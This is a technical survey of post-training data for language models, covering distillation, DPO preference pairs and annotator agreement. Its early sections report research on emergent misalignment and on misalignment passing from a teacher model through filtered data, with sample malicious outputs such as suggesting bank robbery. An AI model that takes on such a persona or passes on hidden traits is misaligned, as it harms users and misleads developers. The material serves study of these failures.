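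Later work shows that ability can also pass from one model to another. DeepSeek's distilled models became strong at competition mathematics by imitating 800,000 of R1's answers, most of them with the reasoning written out. The written reasoning probably helps because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Imitation still stops helping at some point, as it did when the Olmo team continued training on answers from Qwen 3 32B.

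Copying a teacher model can also make the student's answers less varied, because SFT rewards the student for writing what the teacher usually writes. If the teacher begins most answers with the same phrase, the student learns to do so too, and 16 answers sampled for the same prompt will mostly share that opening. The Olmo team used several teachers, which should help a little. It also had to remove traces of them, including mentions of other developers and, in some of the reasoning, long passages in Chinese or expressions of Chinese political values.

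Filtering can't remove everything a teacher model passes on. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned, meaning that it often gave harmful or malicious answers. It wrote only sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Another copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

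In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had the student write all the answers itself, while the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token. The misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than through SFT on the teacher's answers. In these experiments, the student and teacher started from the same model. Developers who take answers from an unrelated model may face less of this risk, but they still have reason to check the teacher's behavior as well as its answers.

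### Emergent misalignment

The misaligned teachers in these experiments are based on a 2025 discovery by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the prompt asked for it for educational purposes.

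In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of correctness. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and had GPT-4o write three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and asked each resulting model 44 questions on other topics.

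Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, while training on wrong ones caused a good deal in every subject. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, although the models trained on obvious errors also gave more absurd answers, which the researchers did not count.

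The effect also appears outside OpenAI's models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.

This is hard to reconcile with s1, which learned well even though nearly half the solutions in its training set were wrong. But s1's wrong solutions were failed attempts at hard problems, whereas GPT-4o had been instructed to write bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned before training or became slightly incoherent during it. Honest mistakes may therefore harm a model's behavior much less than answers that look deliberately deceptive.

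### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues argue that training on bad advice makes the model take on a character it learned in pretraining. They looked for features of GPT-4o's internal activity that increased after training on wrong answers. They call the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. When they rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some of the models wrote of having a "bad boy" persona. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the training probably brought out a malicious character that was already there.

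Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of these persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on prompts and answers that a model had written from the same material did. It seems to matter that the bad behaviour in the training data comes from the assistant rather than from a character in a story.

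*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow training wears away the safety training a model has already had. If that were the only cause, narrow training should have had little effect on a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before they trained it on wrong answers, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Afterwards it was broadly misaligned, much as the ordinary version was. But it had still learned to be helpful, and the training could have worn that away. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also becomes worse at telling characters apart, so that its range of personas shrinks. More than one of these explanations may be right.

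Askin and colleagues studied how the misalignment spreads to other subjects and tasks. They made harmful training sets for three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing), then tested each trained model on every combination. The misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. A model trained on harmful medical advice was likely to give harmful financial advice too, but less likely to write a harmful summary of a medical text. This may be partly because it is harder to write a harmful summary that still makes sense. A developer who tests a model only on the subject of its new training data could easily miss the problem.

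### Small sets that improve conduct

The effects of good examples also extend beyond the tasks they cover. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and removed the misalignment completely by training it on 200 harmless examples. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. The choice of data therefore matters less for removing misalignment than for causing it. However, these models had all behaved well before they became misaligned, and returning a model to its earlier character is probably easier than giving it a new one.

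When the prompt gave an innocent purpose for the insecure code, the model no longer learned to be malicious, which suggests that reasons matter too. A developer might use the same effect to teach good conduct by including the reasons for each choice in the demonstrations. Some training methods use written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its answers using a list of principles, and in deliberative alignment it learns the text of safety rules and reasons about them before it answers.

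Tice and colleagues propose adding documents to pretraining to complement such methods. The documents show an AI system choosing the good action and explain why it avoided the bad one. Misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% even on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining text reduced misaligned choices only to 22%, so good examples helped more than the absence of bad ones. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training.

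This set contained about 5.5 billion tokens, so it was not small. Tice and colleagues did not compare documents that give reasons with documents that only show the behaviour, so the reasons may have contributed little. The model's behaviour then got slightly worse during ordinary SFT and DPO. They attribute this to safety examples that dealt with other kinds of risk.

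## What makes a preference pair useful?

A preference pair is useful if one answer is clearly better than the other in a way the developer wants the model to learn. The chosen answer doesn't have to be better than what the model already writes, though that helps. Pairs with a large quality gap can still mislead the model, because the chosen answers may also be longer or formatted differently, and DPO rewards the model for learning any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers.

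### The case for good chosen answers

Researchers disagree about whether the chosen answer has to be good or only better than the rejected one. Pan and colleagues argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open assistant, after SFT. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 prompts from the UltraFeedback comparison set and ranked them with a reward model. They then ran DPO on different combinations of these answers and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that uses an AI judge and corrects for length. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

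| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Making the rejected answer much better lowered performance by about 3 points, while making the chosen answer much worse lowered it by nearly 11. A worse chosen answer also narrows the quality gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

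This is good evidence about chat, but scores on the other tests changed much less. Accuracy in grade-school maths stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% in all seven rows. Even pairs with low-quality chosen answers doubled the model's starting win rate, which is hard to explain if a pair's usefulness depends only on the quality of its chosen answer.

### Learning from weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the quality gap, which they call the delta, can be enough by itself. They removed every answer from UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers and averaged their scores on eight tests:

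| Model | Before training | After SFT on the chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the chosen answers lowered the larger model's score by nearly 8 points, while learning to prefer the same answers to worse ones raised it by 0.6. The gain was small, but it came from training on answers that were mostly worse than the model's own.

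In a simpler experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before fine-tuning. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs trained the model to write more headings without showing how many were enough.

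Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe. For Tülu 3's original comparisons, strong models with up to 72 billion parameters had answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o had scored the answers at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. They had one small model write all the chosen answers and an even smaller one write all the rejected ones. These are the average scores on 11 tests, with Tülu 3 8B after SFT as the starting point:

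| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average score after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | Several models, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best cheap set matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers at 3.98 out of 5 and the original set's at 4.44. The cheap set's labels follow the rule that the larger model's answer is better. When GPT-4o relabelled the set, it agreed with that rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave about the same result (62.9).

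The quality of the chosen answers still mattered up to a point. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than Tülu, helped less than their gap over the rejected answers would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's own, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and the gains kept growing as that model got stronger. Even with answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, SFT improved Tülu less than DPO did with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter one.

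### How both can be right

A theorem from Pan and colleagues helps to reconcile the two views. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones come independently from a distribution $\pi_r$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

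So DPO multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by a factor that depends on how much more common the answer is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If answers are simply right or wrong, the formula is easier to write with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\text{odds after DPO} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{\text{odds among chosen answers}}{\text{odds among rejected answers}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

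Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, so its odds of being right are 1. The chosen answers are right 40% of the time (odds of 0.67) and the rejected ones 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). With $\beta = 1$, the model's odds after DPO are $0.67/0.25 = 2.67$, so it is now right about 73% of the time. Imitating the chosen answers perfectly would have lowered its accuracy to 40%.

The result depends just as much on the rejected answers. Here is the same model with other combinations, still with $\beta = 1$:

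| Chosen answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right | Model's accuracy after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 10% | 86% |
| 40% | 20% | 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% |

In the last two rows, the rejected answers are exactly as good as the model's own, and DPO brings the model to the level of the chosen answers. In these cases, Pan and colleagues are right that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. In the first two rows, the rejected answers are worse than the model's own, and the model ends up better than either the chosen or the rejected answers.

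Pan and colleagues expect the rejected answers to matter less in practice because many differences between bad answers are irrelevant. If no chosen answer is gibberish, replacing a poor rejected answer with gibberish gives the model little new information about which good answers to prefer.

They also analyse a version of DPO that keeps the chosen answers fixed but draws new rejected answers from the model as it trains. When $\beta$ is small, each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up about as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's down. Because the rejected answers are sampled from the model itself, the downward pushes cancel out on average, leaving approximately SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. In their test with the best UltraFeedback answers, ordinary SFT reached a win rate of 35.8% and this version of DPO reached 37.6%.

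That SFT result also helps explain the disagreement. Imitating these chosen answers nearly tripled the model's win rate, so the answers must have been much better than the model's own, at least for chat. Geng and colleagues mostly used chosen answers that were no better than the model's own. Imitating such answers does harm, so any improvement has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

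### What a small beta does

Developers commonly set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, so the odds in the example would rise to $2.67^{10}$, or about 18,000 to 1, and the model would be right 99.99% of the time. No real model improves this much from such answers, because the formula describes a model that can represent any distribution, has unlimited data, and has reached the minimum of the loss. Real training stops long before that minimum.

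A small $\beta$ lets the model move far in the direction the pairs point. If that direction is slightly wrong, training for longer also makes the error larger. Geng and colleagues proved a similar effect for a simple classifier, which can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is.

In their proof, the classifier labels each input $x$ as 0 or 1. For each input, the stronger teacher supplies a chosen label $y_c$ and the weaker one a rejected label $y_r$, and the training step moves the classifier's parameters in proportion to

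$$(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The classifier's parameters change only when the two teachers disagree. In those cases the stronger teacher is right more often, so the steps point towards the correct parameters on average. The teachers' mistakes also push the parameters in other directions, but with enough parameters, those directions usually have little to do with the classifier's own mistakes, so they do little harm at first. A classifier that is right 80% of the time can therefore usually improve with teachers that are right 63% and 56% of the time, if training stops before the effects of the teachers' mistakes build up.

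### How large the gap should be

To test how the size of the quality gap between a pair's two answers matters, Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 possible ways, always marking the larger model's answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved until the average score gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

DPO on two of the 21 sets made Tülu worse. These sets paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32-billion and 14-billion ones, so both answers in each pair were much better than Tülu's own. DPO lowered the probability of both, which probably means Tülu learned to avoid some good answers.

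The Olmo 3 team ran into a similar problem. For its predecessor, OLMo 2, several models had answered each prompt and an AI judge had scored the answers. Ettinger and colleagues updated this process with newer models and a better judge, and compared the results on nine tests:

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | Chat win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's comparisons | 55.5 | 35.2 |
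| Newer models and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

The newer models wrote better answers, but the average didn't improve. The team suspects that nearly all the answers were good, which left too little contrast between chosen and rejected ones. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse added 2 points. The better answers did raise the chat win rate by 12 points, and Pan and colleagues also found their largest differences on this chat test. A developer who looked only at chat would therefore have missed the lack of improvement in the average.

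Pairs from the same two Qwen models also improved Olmo 3 Think, which had got worse when trained to imitate the larger model's answers. The two Qwen models' average scores on ten tests were far apart, at 83.2 and 35.1.

Many pairs in public datasets contain two answers of similar quality. In UltraFeedback, an AI judge's scores for the two answers differ by less than one point in about half the pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of this difference and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Chat results got worse as the difference shrank. But the preferred answers may also have been better in pairs with larger differences, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the difference itself.

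Preference training on close pairs can fail even when their labels are correct. When two answers share most of their wording, a step that makes the rejected one less likely can easily make the chosen one less likely too. Pang and colleagues avoided this by running DPO on the clearer pairs first, then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5. This did better on chat tests than DPO on all the pairs. A close pair may contain two good answers, and SFT can train on one without making the other less likely.

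### Gaps in reasoning

Quality is harder to define for a long worked solution than for a chat answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model and 16,500 maths problems. In one set of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, and a checker made sure that the chosen ones were right and the rejected ones wrong. In another, a 7-billion-parameter version of s1 wrote the chosen solutions and a 3-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones, with no checking. DPO gave similar gains on both sets, but SFT on the s1 solutions made the model worse.

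Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with stronger ones, up to 49 billion parameters, hardly changed the maths results but steadily improved those in science and programming, which the training problems didn't cover. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was already too good at maths to gain much from these problems.

An AI judge also rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. One was step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before. The gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 points when the weakest model wrote the chosen solutions to about 2 when the strongest did. The gaps in factual accuracy, arithmetic, overall strategy and concision also grew, so the experiment doesn't show which of the five produced the improvement.

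In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tested how much the final answer matters. They had a single 4-billion-parameter model write all the solutions to 3,500 problems, then paired the solutions in four ways: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. The four sets raised the trained model's maths score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Right over wrong gave the largest gain, but even wrong over right improved the score.

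This experiment is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the useful signal is in the reasoning rather than the final answer, though the conclusion may be true. The four results are within 1.1 points of each other, and the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, which could account for some of the gain. If the model is learning from the gap between the paired answers, reversing the labels should also make it worse. That happened when Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer a weaker model's answers to its own, which lowered its average score from 63.9 to 63.2.

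### Style as a shortcut

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, their writing habits also separate the two. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single habit can predict the label. If a stylistic feature $f$, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a guesser that sees nothing else is right with probability

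$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose 80% of chosen answers have bullet points and 30% of rejected ones do. In 56% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.7$), only the chosen answer has them, so the guesser is right. In 38%, both answers have them or neither does, so the guesser tosses a coin and is right half the time. Overall, the guesser is right in $56\% + 19\% = 75\%$ of pairs, which matches the formula. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure.

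The overall figures can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its programming answers, and the rejected model does the opposite. With equal numbers of maths and programming prompts, each model uses bullet points in half its answers, so $\text{Acc}_f$ is only 50% for the whole set. But $\text{Acc}_f$ is 90% within each subject, and a language model can easily distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

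The theorem from Pan and colleagues suggests how much harm this might do. If bullet points appear in 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, their odds ratio is 9.3, compared with 2.67 for correctness in the earlier example. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would multiply the odds of bullet points by about 5 billion and the odds of a right answer by only 18,000. Training never gets that far, but it pushes the model more strongly toward bullet points than toward right answers.

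Curci and colleagues took a set of preference pairs made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with answers from many models and labels from an AI judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a fixed pair of models, always labeling the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on the original set raised the OLMo 2 model's average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

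The difference in length was obvious in some of these sets:

| Source of the answers | Pairs in which the chosen answer was longer | Median difference, in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, so length can't be the only problem. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected maths answers using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks. It would score a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one fixed pair of models and 100% for another.

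The models being trained probably learned such shortcuts too. With the fixed pairs, they learned to score the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often than with the original set, but their test results were worse. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence linking those differences to the poor results is indirect.

The difference between 4.80 and −0.14 also exaggerates the value of using many models, because only the original set had a judge. For a fairer comparison, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, then made each pair from two different tiers without judging the answers. With so many models, a particular habit is less likely to always be on the chosen side. Three of the four models they trained gained more from these pairs than from fixed pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example,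 gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. Mistral 7B gained almost nothing either way. All the gains were well below those from the judged set, so variety seems to explain only part of that set's advantage.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who used fixed pairs to raise Tülu's score by 6 points and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's by 5. The two groups trained different models on different prompts, and neither tested what caused the difference. The Olmo 3 results suggest combining judged and fixed pairs, which did better together than either did alone.

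### Length in Olmo 3's pairs

Even when an AI judge picks the chosen answer, it tends to be the longer one, because AI judges often prefer longer answers. In a fifth of Olmo 3's judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the gap was at least 564 tokens, because the larger model writes more. Training on such pairs made Olmo 3's own answers much longer.

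Longer answers were useful for reasoning but a nuisance in conversation. For the Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Scores on maths tests fell after DPO because the model wrote out less of its working, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers when testing the models by hand.

After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the filtered pairs also did better than the one trained on unfiltered pairs, and its training was more stable. The team limited the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning and suspects that a concise model could make better use of that space.

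For multi-turn conversations, the team made pairs that differed only in the last reply. If earlier replies had also differed, one conversation might have been better in one turn and worse in another, and the label couldn't have shown which difference mattered.

### On-policy answers

The same model writes both answers in an on-policy pair, so the pair also avoids differences between two models' writing habits. A judge may still favour one style, though.

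Pan and colleagues added answers from the Tülu model itself to the UltraFeedback pairs. Making these 10% of the data raised the chat win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the other chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% didn't help further. With good chosen answers, accuracy in grade-school maths rose by about a point, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two.

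A few on-policy answers helped, but they couldn't make up for low-quality chosen answers. The researchers didn't try larger shares of on-policy data because earlier work had found that too much can make training unstable. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, however, a heavily trained Llama model did better when trained only on its own answers, so the best share probably depends on the model.

### Prompts

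A vague prompt makes for a poor preference pair, because the judge has to guess what the user wanted. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the prompts in five public preference datasets. It rated more than three quarters of the prompts as good or excellent in four of the datasets, but rated 35% as average or worse in the fifth, HelpSteer.

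DPO on HelpSteer raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's average on 14 tests only from 50.1 to 50.4, while DPO on Tülu 3's preference pairs raised it to 54.0. HelpSteer is also much smaller, so its prompts may not be the reason for the smaller gain. The subject of the prompts also mattered. Training only on programming pairs raised one programming score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered a science score from 55.0 to 45.1, and the overall average barely changed.

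Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture from all five sets, keeping pairs that had good prompts and labels that agreed with a separate reward model. The mixture was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's set and did better on the main tests. Using either filter alone was not enough.

Training on preference pairs about a subject doesn't reliably improve a model's skill in that subject. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of programming prompts in Olmo 3's pairs, the programming scores fell. They think this is because the two answers to a programming prompt don't necessarily differ in programming skill. For example, both answers may contain working code and differ only in how much they explain it. The team used what it had learned to design nine mixtures by hand, and found that these did better than near-uniform random sampling. But the best of nine mixtures has a slight advantage from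 luck when compared with a single baseline.

### Selecting pairs

Because pairs vary so much, a developer might be able to train on only the best ones. Lee and colleagues took 16,500 pairs with solutions from the 32-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter s1 models. For each of their five qualities, they selected the pairs with the largest gap. Training on the top 5,000 gave about the same results as training on all 16,500. On hard maths problems, the model scored 60% after training on the full set, and within 0.65 points of that after training on the 5,000-pair sets. Training on just 1,000 pairs improved the model's score on these problems by up to 2.3 points.

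Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results. But the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence included 87% of the top 1,000 for overall strategy, so the judge may not have been measuring two separate qualities. Lee and colleagues also don't report results for 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so their experiment shows that 5,000 pairs were enough, but not that the selection helped.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared a method for selecting preference pairs with picking pairs at random. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a judge labels some of the resulting pairs. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then picked the pairs of answers to those prompts whose implied DPO scores differed most.

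Selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate and made each round of training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

Selection did help one weak model, Gemma 2B, when training it to be harmless. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With selected pairs, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value. The collapse wasn't visible in the win rates, since with the weakest judge some models had win rates above 90% even though their general accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points.

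Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which favoured pairs that the model already scored very differently. Asghari and colleagues instead chose the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict, and their online method needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as offline training. They also used a separate reward model to estimate that uncertainty, so selection may work better in their setup than it did with DPO alone.

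## How far do annotators agree, and what does disagreement do to the model?

When two people compare the same two answers, they typically prefer the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Developers can make up for random mistakes by collecting more comparisons, but this doesn't help when people want different things or when most annotators make the same mistake.

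### Published agreement rates

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment at OpenAI, labelers picked the best of several answers. A labeler and one of the authors made the same choice 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries. Random guesses match less often with several options than with two, so these figures show more agreement than the same figures would for a choice between two answers.

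For its next project on summaries, OpenAI gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures come from comparing pairs of summaries by one small model and exclude cases where someone had no preference. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labelers' skill and the difficulty of the comparison.

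InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic reported 63% agreement with its annotators in 2022. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites that figure and reports that when new annotators labeled existing comparisons, they matched the original labels 59% of the time.

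*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a project that generates preference data in Chinese, reports a higher rate of agreement. Three PhD students labelled 300 pairs, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 80%. The answers came from a pool of 65 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs were probably easy to judge.

### Agreement and chance

A raw percentage means little without knowing how often guesses would match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_0$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

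$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it when there are more than two annotators or some labels are missing.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists 14 studies in which people sorted texts by topic or content. In one of them, annotators agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.372. Two people who each tagged 9% of the texts at random would agree on about 84% of all the texts, because most would get no tag from either.

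When annotators choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa equals $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the observed agreement rate. Agreement of 73% therefore gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

Reported agreement is much higher for recent human datasets. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science and programming. They collected three to five labels per pair on a six-point scale, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped any pair on which even those three differed widely. They then calculated kappa on the remaining labels.

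Keeping only the closest three of five labels raises kappa even if the annotators are no more reliable. With only two options, at least three of any five labels match, so this selection would produce perfect agreement even if annotators chose at random. A six-point scale weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The version of kappa used here also counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones, so two annotators who slightly prefer opposite answers barely lower it.

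In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept the three closest ratings and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used all the original labels and found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences between answers. Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, which has four human annotators per pair.

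### What disagreement costs

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad (1 - 2\varepsilon)^2 = 2A - 1$$

Now suppose a developer wants to find out whether answers with a worked example are better than answers without one. Error-free labels would favour the worked example in a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + g$ of comparisons, where $g$ is small. Errors turn some of its wins into losses and some losses into wins, so the observed share is

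$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+g\right) + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-g\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\,g$$

The lead shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, but the random variation in a share measured from $n$ comparisons stays at about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. To make the lead stand out as clearly as before, the developer needs more comparisons by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

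| Agreement | Error rate of each annotator | Comparisons needed, compared with error-free labels | Labels a perfect reward model would match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5% | 1.3 times | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times | 89% |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times | 84% |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 times | 75% |
| 59% | 29% | 5.6 times | 71% |

The last column helps interpret reward-model scores. Meta's reward model matched 72% of Anthropic's labels for helpfulness. If Anthropic's 63% agreement came from independent errors, even a perfect reward model would match only about 75%, so 72% would be close to the best possible score.

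The formula applies to close calls. If error-free labels would always favour the same answer, one error-free comparison would be enough to identify it. With a 16% error rate, the majority of five comparisons would still be wrong about 3% of the time.

It also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Annotators would show the same 73% agreement if they labeled 46% of pairs correctly every time and guessed at random on the other 54%. The developer could then discard the guessed pairs and have only correct labels left. Real data probably falls between these two cases. Llama 2's safety reward model, for example, matched 94.3% of labels on the clearest pairs but only 55.3% on the closest ones. Near-ties contribute little to training, and a developer who wants fewer wrong labels should check them first.

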